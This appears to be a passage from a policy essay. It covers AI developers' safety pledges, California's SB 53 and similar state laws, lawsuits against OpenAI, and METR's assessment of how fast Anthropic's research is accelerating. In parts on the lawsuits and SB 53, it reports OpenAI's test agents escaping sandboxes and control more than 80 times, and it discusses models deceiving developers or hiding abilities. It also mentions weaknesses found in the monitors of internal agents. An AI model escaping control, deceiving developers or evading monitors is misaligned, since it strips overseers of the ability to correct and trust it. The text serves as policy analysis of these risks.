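These evaluators could raise *p*, the chance that others learn of a breach, more than any resignation has. They can look for problems while the company can still fix them, and they can report what they find without giving up a career. They also offer a lawful way for internal evidence to reach an outside safety organization. The agreement came six weeks after OpenAI dismissed three researchers for allegedly providing such evidence without permission. But the company decides what the agreement covers and what must stay confidential. When METR assessed how fast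 Anthropic's research was accelerating, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Evaluators may therefore be unable to show readers the basis for their conclusions, even when they are free to publish those conclusions.

Staff pressure probably helped make these arrangements attractive, but the incidents gave the companies a more direct reason. By August 31 Anthropic was already planning an independent METR review of its models' unauthorized actions. In their letter, staff had asked for technical and governance tools to pace development but had not mentioned evaluators. The evaluators cannot order a pause, so a bad report would have an effect only if managers, employees, customers or officials acted on it.

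### The chief executives and the proposed law

Altman said in his July 28 interview that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that Amodei called for a slowdown in September and that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him. Their agreement is unusual because they are direct competitors. They can sincerely support a joint slowdown while they keep building, because each may believe that stopping alone would only help the others. But outsiders cannot test whether they believe this until someone offers the companies a slowdown that would bind them all.

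Amodei moved closer to such an offer in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlined a law requiring the leading developers to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators. The government could block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This wait would directly limit how fast AI could improve itself, the danger that most concerned the signers of the July letter. Amodei opposes a general pause.

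David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape regulation to benefit themselves. The charge has some basis, because a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can pay for testers and withstand waiting periods more easily than a new competitor can, and it would know the rules well if its chief executive had proposed them. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to look responsible, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. However, the power to block training would apply most often to the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic, and Amodei confined the plan to frontier developers. Any harm to smaller firms would depend on where lawmakers set the limits.

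Sacks's objection also matters because the July letter was addressed to the government he advises. Without federal support, the signers' main request fails, and their employers can keep saying they would slow down if everyone else did.

Public opinion favored the signers. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), an AP-NORC poll published on October 8, 64 percent of US adults said AI was developing too fast and only 8 percent said too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73 percent of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. It also compares five surveys, and in each of them more Americans felt negative about AI than positive.

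People who tell pollsters they are worried about AI may still use a chatbot whose developer has dropped a pledge, as customers did after the departures from OpenAI in 2024. Politicians have more reason to respond to that worry. In the AP-NORC poll, majorities of both Republicans and Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, so an official who dismisses a slowdown as a favor to large companies may be at odds with his own party's voters.

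## State laws that make published frameworks enforceable

Since January 1, 2026, California has been able to fine a large AI developer for failing to follow its own safety framework. State law requires each company to publish a framework and follow it, which turns a voluntary pledge into a legal duty, though the company still chooses what the framework says. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect in 2027. The attorneys general of California and Florida have also sued OpenAI under older, broader laws, alleging in part that it misled the public about safety. But a developer that finds its framework too strict can still replace it with a looser one.

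### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, according to the text in AGORA, an archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Its main duties apply to large developers, meaning those that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects. These include the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards for models that reach them, the security of unreleased weights, and the dangers of models that the company uses only internally. The law does not set the thresholds or specify the safeguards, so a company with a weak framework could comply with the law as long as the framework covered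 all ten subjects and the company followed it.

The rules on safety reports are stricter. A developer must publish a report by the day it deploys a new frontier model, and a large developer must also summarize its risk assessments and outsiders' role in them. Deployment means letting others use the model, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Google explained its late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro by saying the release was "experimental". That would be a weak defense under SB 53 for a model open to hundreds of millions of people, assuming the model was large enough for the law to cover.

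SB 53 also bars any frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. It bars large developers from making such statements about following their frameworks. Statements are exempt if they were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

Only the attorney general can sue for these violations, and the maximum penalty is $1 million each. OpenAI's revenue is about $50 billion in 2026, so it takes in that much in roughly ten minutes. One breach might involve several violations, but the fine alone will rarely come close to *G*, the gain from releasing an important model early. A court ruling might hurt a company more than the fine, because customers and officials could rely on it instead of judging a technical dispute themselves.

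The law may do more to raise *p*, the chance that others learn of a breach. It protects some employees who report one, and it requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal models. But the summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so they do not inform customers or potential recruits.

### Revisions and separate compliance documents

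Under SB 53, a developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It does not need the state's approval, and the law sets no standard for the justification. The law therefore adds a fine for breaching a pledge but hardly changes *V*, what a developer loses by revising it. This gives a company with a burdensome pledge another reason to revise it rather than breach it.

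Anthropic removed its pause pledge less than eight weeks after the law took effect. It published the new policy together with its reasons, which is all the law requires for such a change. By July 2026, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Some of these changes predate the law, which gives the state no power to reverse any of them.

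There is a reasonable case for letting companies change, and even loosen, their frameworks without official approval. Officials who had to approve every change would need to understand the tests as well as the companies do, and they might block improvements. Companies that could never loosen a framework would also have a strong reason to promise very little.

It is less clear which of a company's promises the law covers. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic has published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its statutory obligations. Anthropic could argue that the law requires it to follow only this document, and that its RSP remains voluntary. If a court agreed, the company could break a promise found only in the RSP without violating the duty to comply with its framework. A developer could then keep that duty from applying to its ambitious promises by putting them in a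 separate document.

The attorney general could reply that SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for assessing and managing catastrophic risk, and that the RSP fits this definition. The attorney general could also point out that the ban on misleading statements covers anything Anthropic says about managing catastrophic risk, whichever document it appears in. This second argument would help if the company claimed to have a safeguard that did not exist, but much less if it sincerely made a promise and later dropped it.

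OpenAI would find it harder to argue that the Preparedness Framework has no legal force, because its own document for regulators calls the framework the "foundation" of its approach.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation that a company had broken SB 53 in this way came within weeks. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI had no definitive evidence of whether the model reached its High threshold for cybersecurity, so as a precaution it treated the model as its first to do so.

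For a model with that rating, the Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards against the model deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of ignoring this provision and said the company did not appear to have put the safeguards in place before the release.

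OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined strong hacking ability with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. It had explained this reading in the safety report it published with the model. It had concluded from its tests and its internal experts' judgment that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy, though it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy.

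Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global rankings for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before relying on it.

The last objection is persuasive, because a company that interprets its own rules on the day of a release can usually find a reading that permits the release. But OpenAI may not have needed such a reading, because SB 53 seems to let a developer change its framework first and publish the change up to 30 days later. If OpenAI had formally amended the clause that week and given its reasons, the same release might have been lawful. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the law requires a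 company to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The actions it has since announced against OpenAI concern a different event, the attack on Hugging Face in July.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and, like California's law, covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million, the same as California's maximum.

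Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor could have examined OpenAI's evidence on the autonomy of GPT-5.3-Codex, which the Midas Project could not. The audit requirement could raise *p* more than any other change in the two laws, though that depends largely on how independent the auditors are and how much of their findings they can publish.

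The European Union has a code of practice that spells out what its AI Act requires of the most capable models. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act binds developers either way. Under the Act, the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For OpenAI, 3 percent would be about $1.5 billion, which could outweigh the gain from many breaches.

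### Suing over misleading safety claims

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. Under the law, developers must report incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. They must also report when a model deceives its developer to escape control, but only if the deception materially raises the risk of a catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's models were being tested on hacking when they escaped, and KQED reported that the law excludes that kind of evaluation.

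State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considered it strong and that he had needed a bill the governor would sign. OpenAI then asked California to amend the law to require developers to monitor models for such incidents during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The company had fought Wiener's earlier bill in 2024, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* noted. OpenAI was already planning to monitor its own tests more closely, so the new rule would have required little change from it and would also have bound its competitors.

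The office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September and sued the company on November 16, without waiting for an amendment. The title page of the office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The unfair competition law also covers business practices that violate other statutes, so the case could still involve SB 53.

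The state comes close to accusing OpenAI of breaking a safety pledge. According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but it missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. The state also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. These claims concern OpenAI's conduct when it made the assurances, so revising the assurances later would not answer them.

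The investigation has already revealed information that outsiders did not have. Bonta's office says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The office also accuses the company of stonewalling by answering subpoenas with public blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI said it had improved safety since the summer, according to Wells (2026), *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, in the Wall Street Journal.

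Florida had already sued OpenAI under consumer-protection law in June. The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) cites the 20 percent compute pledge, which it dates to 2022, a year too early, and alleges that the Superalignment team received only 1 to 2 percent, mostly on the oldest chips. It also alleges that OpenAI gave GPT-4o one week of safety testing instead of the months it needed, despite the Preparedness Framework.

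Most of the Florida case concerns harm to people who used ChatGPT, including children, and the state cites the compute pledge mainly as evidence of how Sam Altman runs the company. This may be because Florida has to show that OpenAI's claims were likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to that consumer's detriment. Someone who uses ChatGPT for recipes would struggle to show that she lost anything when OpenAI withheld chips from research on future AI. She has a clearer connection to poor testing of the model she used, and the state lists false claims about adequate testing among OpenAI's deceptive acts. Karpoff drew the same distinction in his research, between trading partners and strangers.

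Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each willful violation. ChatGPT has millions of users in the state, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. If it counted each of 100,000 misled users as a separate violation, the maximum would be $1 billion.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could bring a similar federal case because it polices deceptive business practices. Duball cited reports that an FTC inquiry into OpenAI and other developers was likely to escalate (*OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

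On November 12, Public Citizen and three other advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's unfair competition law, seeking to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The opening of the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies less on broken promises than on the companies' own warnings, such as Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that AI goes "really, really badly". If such suits succeed, executives will have a reason to say less about danger. SB 53's ban on misleading statements limits how far they can play down the danger, but it does not require them to discuss it in interviews.

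State officials can also obtain a binding promise when a company needs something from them. OpenAI needed the consent of the California and Delaware attorneys general for its 2025 restructuring and made 20 concessions to get it, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). The concession the group considers most important requires directors of the new corporation to consider only OpenAI's mission of making AI benefit humanity when they make decisions about safety and security. OpenAI wrote these terms into agreements with the two states, so it presumably cannot loosen them by posting a new version on its website.

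### Investor suits

American investors can sue a company if a materially false statement led them to pay too much for its shares. The rules are strictest for registration statements such as Anthropic's Form S-1, because buyers do not have to prove the company meant to deceive them. A claim about Anthropic's safeguards could carry more legal risk in that filing than in a blog post.

No investor appears to have brought such a suit over an AI safety pledge. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares when they made, and later broke or revised, their best-known pledges, and Google's late safety report was minor for a company of its size. A company can also defend itself by showing that it intended to keep the promise when it made it, or that the promise was too vague to rely on.

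More fundamentally, investors can recover only what they lost. Anthropic's shareholders would struggle to show a loss from the end of the pause pledge, since the company's valuation rose afterward. Securities law is more likely to matter after a disaster, when the share price has fallen and lawyers compare what the company said about its safeguards with what it had done.

### Federal efforts to override the states

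The frameworks' legal force depends on state laws that parts of the federal government want to remove. In 2025 Congress rejected a proposed ban on state AI regulation. Supporters then tried to add an override to the annual defense bill, and 36 attorneys general from both parties wrote to oppose it, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). The final bill did not include the override.

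The Trump administration also tried to act without Congress. The Federal Communications Commission opened an inquiry into overriding state AI laws, which California's attorney general opposed (*Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*). In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, but this one told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

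These efforts had not displaced the state laws by November 2026. SB 53 was in force, and New York had opened registration for the developers its act will cover. The federal approach was still voluntary. Duball reported in October that companies were starting to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework that Trump had laid out.

SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. It also lets developers meet its incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard that California accepts as at least roughly equivalent. If federal law overrode SB 53 without a similar requirement that developers follow their published frameworks, those frameworks would become voluntary again. Florida's suit might survive such an override because it relies on a law that prohibits deceiving consumers in any industry.

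## Costs and stakes when AI research is automated

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had reached its research-automation threshold, the point at which AI greatly speeds up the work of AI researchers. Its framework did not require it to pause. In an illustrative calculation, a 90-day pause could cost a leading developer about 15 times as much as it would expect to lose by refusing to pause, which suggests why a company would avoid promising one. Resignations could still make refusal too expensive if the people who left were the ones keeping the company ahead, but automation may leave fewer such people.

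### What Anthropic's threshold requires

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, no longer measures its threshold for automated AI research against the pace of 2018–2024 and gives two ways to reach it. The first is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is met if the company sees or expects AI capabilities improving twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. Automation must also plausibly account for much of that doubling, and the trend must point to still faster progress.

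In the policy's example of a doubling in the rate of progress, a developer normally triples both the computing power it uses and the efficiency of its training methods each year, a ninefold gain overall. At double that rate, it would make two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

The July version also narrowed the threshold. Anthropic would not consider it crossed if AI made research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but only enough to offset a slowdown from other causes. Anthropic reasoned that progress might then stay steady instead of accelerating. The distinction is fair, but Anthropic introduced it when its models were already close to the threshold.

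Once it reaches the threshold, Anthropic plans to keep and analyze logs of all critical AI development, test its models systematically for dangerous tendencies, and fund ambitious security research. It also plans to get better at finding jailbreaks than the outsiders it pays to look for them. Outside review of heavily redacted Risk Reports also becomes mandatory. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by citing the risks from other companies' models, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

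None of these steps requires a delay. Anthropic's remaining promises to delay depend on how close and how careful its competitors are, and Anthropic mostly judges both itself.

### METR's estimates

METR had doubted Anthropic's account of automated research since the spring. In a May review of the company's February Risk Report, METR agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, and METR objected that the sample was too small and that the company had counted one missing answer as negative.

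In August Anthropic reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code it added to its products and systems. Research was significantly faster as a result but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was a speed-up of just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from other figures in the report.

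In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed with the August report that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold, which was apparently the factor of two. Readers of the public report waited about 12 weeks to learn this.

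The same day, METR published a broader study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at the company from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models.

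METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one scale. Since October 2025, scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

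When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. This might mean that the index had understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models to such tests less than other developers do. The unreleased models also affected the result. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the public models alone could be read as showing steady progress with a single jump at Mythos. That reading no longer fits once the unreleased models are added.

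According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. The researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Lorica cautions that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

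Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk and to say whether they depended on the missing material. Readers know that stronger evidence exists but cannot judge whether it is convincing.

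### The declaration and the response

Anthropic had come close to making the declaration a week earlier. In a November 2 amendment to the filing for its planned share sale, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) that the company also said it had sometimes noticed large increases in the speed of its research only after they happened. Anthropic did not think any existing model had met the threshold.

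Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study, disagreed. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), published on November 6, she compared METR's findings with the wording of Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company already appeared to have crossed the threshold. Four days later, Anthropic declared in another amendment that it had, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

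METR may have hastened the declaration, but the dates do not prove it. Anthropic already expected to reach the threshold, and it must have known METR's conclusions before the public did, because it had chosen what to redact. It also had a legal reason to be frank, because investors can sue over misleading statements in such a filing. As IT之家 noted, a company selling shares can also benefit from announcing that its AI is speeding up its own development.

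The declaration fits Karnofsky's argument that a company is more honest about its models when a finding does not force it to stop. Neither the declaration nor OpenAI's August warning about Astra shows that a developer would make such a finding if it then had to pause for months.

The press had already noticed the contrast between Anthropic's speed and its chief executive's public position. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press that METR had been working inside the company when Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down. Anthropic did not immediately comment. On November 18, eight days after the declaration, the Future of Life Institute published a statement titled *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Recursive self-improvement is AI building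 better versions of itself.

There is no public sign that staff resigned together, large customers left or officials intervened over the declaration in the weeks that followed. Anthropic also kept its plan to go public. On November 17 it set a price range of $70 to $78 for 825 million shares, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which valued the offering at $58 billion to $64 billion. There was not much of a broken pledge to punish, because Anthropic had given up its pause pledge in February and had now disclosed what its policy required.

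The company did slow down a little by delaying the training of its latest model for at least six weeks.

Other developers' policies call for different steps at this point. OpenAI still promises to halt development at its Critical threshold for self-improvement, but reaching that threshold takes a superhuman AI scientist or a fivefold speed-up. A company moving twice as fast as before would be well short of it. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has thresholds for AI that accelerates or automates research. It recommends stronger protection of the model's weights at those thresholds and calls for a safety review before large-scale internal use.

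### What Anthropic says it could lose

Anthropic told investors that it needs automated research to compete. Its essay *When AI builds itself* uses "closing the loop" for a future stage in which AI agents can build and train new models themselves, so Claude could continuously improve its successors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the original October filing that closing the loop was the core business plan. According to his summary, Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals if it does not close the loop. He also found that the company would slow down only alongside the rest of the industry.

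Given these statements, pausing at the research-automation threshold would set a developer back far more than earlier concessions such as Google's late safety reports. The developer would temporarily give up the thing it expects to decide the competition. The setback also grows as research speeds up. If rivals are progressing at twice their old pace, a company that stops for 90 days falls behind by what used to take six months.

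Anthropic has enough cash to pause research. By Mowshowitz's count, it had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. Its operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). But it had also committed to spend $895.4 billion on compute, and investors who expect it to earn that money back will not welcome idle research chips. It could use some of those chips to serve customers during a pause. Losing ground to competitors would hurt it more than the idle chips would.

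### The price of a 90-day pause

The inequality from the start, *p* × (*T* + *U* + *R*) ≥ *G*, can be applied to a developer about the size of Anthropic. Suppose it had promised to pause for 90 days at the research-automation threshold and was deciding whether to keep its word. The figures are invented for illustration, except for the revenue and the fine.

Take the gain from breaking the pledge first. Suppose that leading the industry is worth $500 billion to the company, about half of what investors thought Anthropic was worth in May. If a pause would reduce its chance of holding that lead by 5 percentage points, then

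*G* = 0.05 × $500 billion = $25 billion.

Now suppose that 200 researchers resign over the broken pledge and that each costs $10 million to replace, so *T* is $2 billion. Customers take away 2 percent of yearly revenue. At the third-quarter rate, revenue is about $68 billion a year, so *U* is $1.36 billion. The company also pays California's maximum fine for one violation, $1 million. If there is an even chance that outsiders find out, the expected loss is

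0.5 × ($2 billion + $1.36 billion + $0.001 billion) ≈ $1.7 billion.

The company would gain almost 15 times as much by breaking the pledge. The table shows which of several changes to the figures would reverse this result.

| Change to the example | Expected loss from breaking the pledge | Gain from breaking it | Does the pledge hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.7 billion | $25 billion | No |
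| Outsiders are certain to find out | $3.4 billion | $25 billion | No |
| Outsiders are certain to find out, and customers withdraw a fifth of revenue | $15.6 billion | $25 billion | No |
| The pause reduces the chance of holding the lead by only 0.3 points | $1.7 billion | $1.5 billion | Yes |
| The resignations reduce the chance of holding the lead by 10 points | $26.7 billion | $25 billion | Yes |

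Customers alone could deter the company only if their leaving would cut its yearly revenue by about a third, even if they were certain to learn of the breach. If the chance of discovery were 50 percent, the loss would have to be about 70 percent. No AI developer has lost anything like that over a safety pledge. A European fine of 3 percent of revenue, about $2 billion, would not be enough to deter the company either.

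Resignations can deter the company if they threaten its lead. Losing 200 replaceable researchers would cost it $2 billion, at $10 million each. Losing 20 people who understood its most important training methods would cost it an expected $50 billion if their departure reduced its chance of keeping a $500 billion lead by 10 percentage points. The loss would probably be larger if they joined the closest competitor. This helps explain why OpenAI's board gave in to the 747 employees who signed a letter in 2023, but its managers did not give in to the safety researchers in 2024. The employees who signed the letter could have destroyed OpenAI's position, whereas the safety researchers were studying a problem that the company could neglect for years without losing its lead.

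The calculation depends heavily on the 5 points, which nobody can measure. A company well ahead of its rivals might lose almost nothing by pausing for 90 days, while one in a close race might lose much more. Executives who want to continue can easily persuade themselves that a pause would be ruinous. If every leading developer had to pause together, *G* could fall to little more than the cost of delayed products, and even the $1.7 billion might be enough.

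The example also leaves out the danger that the pledge is meant to prevent. Suppose the company is worth $1 trillion and going ahead would raise the chance of a disaster that destroys it. The company would then have reason to pause if the added chance were about 2.3 percentage points, even if outsiders imposed only the original $1.7 billion in costs. Most of that reason would come from the risk to the company itself rather than from outside pressure. This self-interest gives the public limited protection, because it reflects only the company's own losses and works only if its leaders believe the risk is that high.

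Anthropic's six-week delay in December suggests that such calculations do not fully describe how companies behave. No pledge required the delay, which would cost nearly $12 billion at the example's rate, since six weeks is a little under half of 90 days. Anthropic may have expected to lose far less to competitors, feared an accident, or cared about safety for its own sake. It also delayed the training of only one model, so its researchers could presumably continue with other work.

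### Whether staff keep their bargaining power

Belfield's argument that AI researchers can force decisions on their employers depends on the researchers being scarce and hard to replace. Automation threatens both conditions, though probably not at the same time. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's engineers ship, on average, eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. That doesn't mean they do eight times as much research, but Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion that some colleagues dispute, estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output.

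Cotra thinks the effect is now much larger. She starts from METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. Models improve through both bigger training runs and better methods, so if training compute is not growing faster, researchers must be improving the methods two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labor and compute for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times the labor, and tripling it takes nine. She adjusts upward because the easiest discoveries are made first, and arrives at roughly ten times the labor. Anthropic staff informally reported about 12 times. Cotra calls her figure very uncertain, and METR's criticism of Anthropic's February survey is a reason not to rely on the staff's figure.

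Automation could increase employees' power as long as the AI still needs their direction. If each researcher now does in a day what used to take ten, the company loses more when one of them resigns, and a strike by the whole research team would stop far more work than it would have in 2023.

In the same simple model, research speed rises with the square root of labor if compute stays the same, so a company that lost a tenth of its researchers would slow down by only about 5 percent. A 90-day pause would lose a company about a quarter of a year's research. For resignations to slow it as much over a year, about 44 percent of its researchers would have to leave and not be replaced. The model treats all researchers as interchangeable, so it understates the effect of losing a few exceptional people, but it suggests that scattered departures like those of 2024 would hardly slow a company's research.

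Employees have less leverage once AI can also direct the research. Under one of the two tests in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a model crosses the threshold when it can fully replace the company's researchers at up to five times their cost. A company with such a model could respond to mass resignations by buying more compute. The resignations would still cost it money, but it would no longer depend on the researchers' knowledge. The declaration of November 10 did not rest on this test. In its November 2 filing, Anthropic wrote that it did not intend to let Claude design frontier models without meaningful human oversight. It was considering a change to the RSP to keep people in control of frontier model development.

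*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that companies might respond to automation by employing far fewer researchers. A handful of people could then make the decisions about dangerous models, and few others inside or outside the company could check them. Each would be extremely hard to replace, so each could do the company great harm by leaving. But the company would presumably choose them partly for their loyalty, and they might be its founders or largest shareholders. They may therefore be less willing to resign in protest than a thousand ordinary employees.

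Many employees also accept the case for racing. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks stayed at Anthropic after publicly agreeing with much of Jacob Coxon's warning. The argument that a pause helps less careful competitors becomes more persuasive when 90 days matter more, and an employee who believes it will think that breaking a pause pledge is regrettable but right. *T* in the inequality is then small, even if the company could not manage without her.

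Going public could make it easier for an AI company's employees to leave. Once shares trade on a stock exchange, employees can usually sell their vested shares after an initial waiting period, without depending on tender offers that the company controls. Those who have become rich may also care less about their next salary. But they might retire quietly, in which case outsiders would learn nothing about whether the company kept its safety pledge.

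### How much outsiders could see

A developer can keep its most capable automated researcher for its own use. Customers would never test it, and rivals would see only the products that came out later. Mowshowitz's comparison of public and internal models shows that anyone who looked only at released models could reasonably have missed Anthropic's acceleration. Anthropic admits that it has missed such changes itself. If managers do not know that they have crossed a threshold, neither staff nor evaluators can accuse them of ignoring it.

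Anthropic's reporting schedule suits slower progress. If AI progress doubles in speed, the six months that may pass between Risk Reports will bring as much progress as a year did before. Anthropic has also promised to publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. To protect very sensitive information, the July version of the RSP guarantees the complete Risk Report to at least 200 employees, rather than to all regular staff. Other regular staff receive a version with minimal redactions. The change is reasonable for a company worried about theft, but it leaves fewer people able to notice when the public report omits something important.

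Automation could also make research easier to inspect. AI agents leave detailed logs, as Chan and colleagues point out, and a company can monitor the agents continuously, which people would not tolerate. If Anthropic achieves its plan to log all critical development work, an embedded evaluator could search those records instead of relying on 15 interviews. This helps only if the monitoring works. METR's *Updates* describes three-week tests of the systems Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their internal agents. METR staff found new weaknesses in both companies' systems, working with a colleague from Redwood Research on OpenAI's.

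METR's work at Anthropic is the best evidence that evaluators can raise *p*. METR found that the private August report expressed less confidence than the public one, and told the public that the company was probably moving about twice as fast as before. But METR could not release most of the evidence, and Anthropic had no obligation to act on METR's conclusion. Employees who want to add evidence have some protection. Anthropic has promised not to silence them with non-disparagement agreements, and since February it has let them ask informally whether something might violate the RSP. These channels help only if Anthropic has made a promise it could be violating.

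### Whether the winner would still need goodwill

Reputation restrains a company that expects to need the same people later, but a developer may think that automated research will settle the competition within a year or two. If it wins, it might no longer need to recruit researchers, and customers might have nowhere better to go. A developer that expects this has little reason to protect its relationships with either group. A company that expects to lose without automated research would reason similarly, because a good reputation is of little use to a business that fails.

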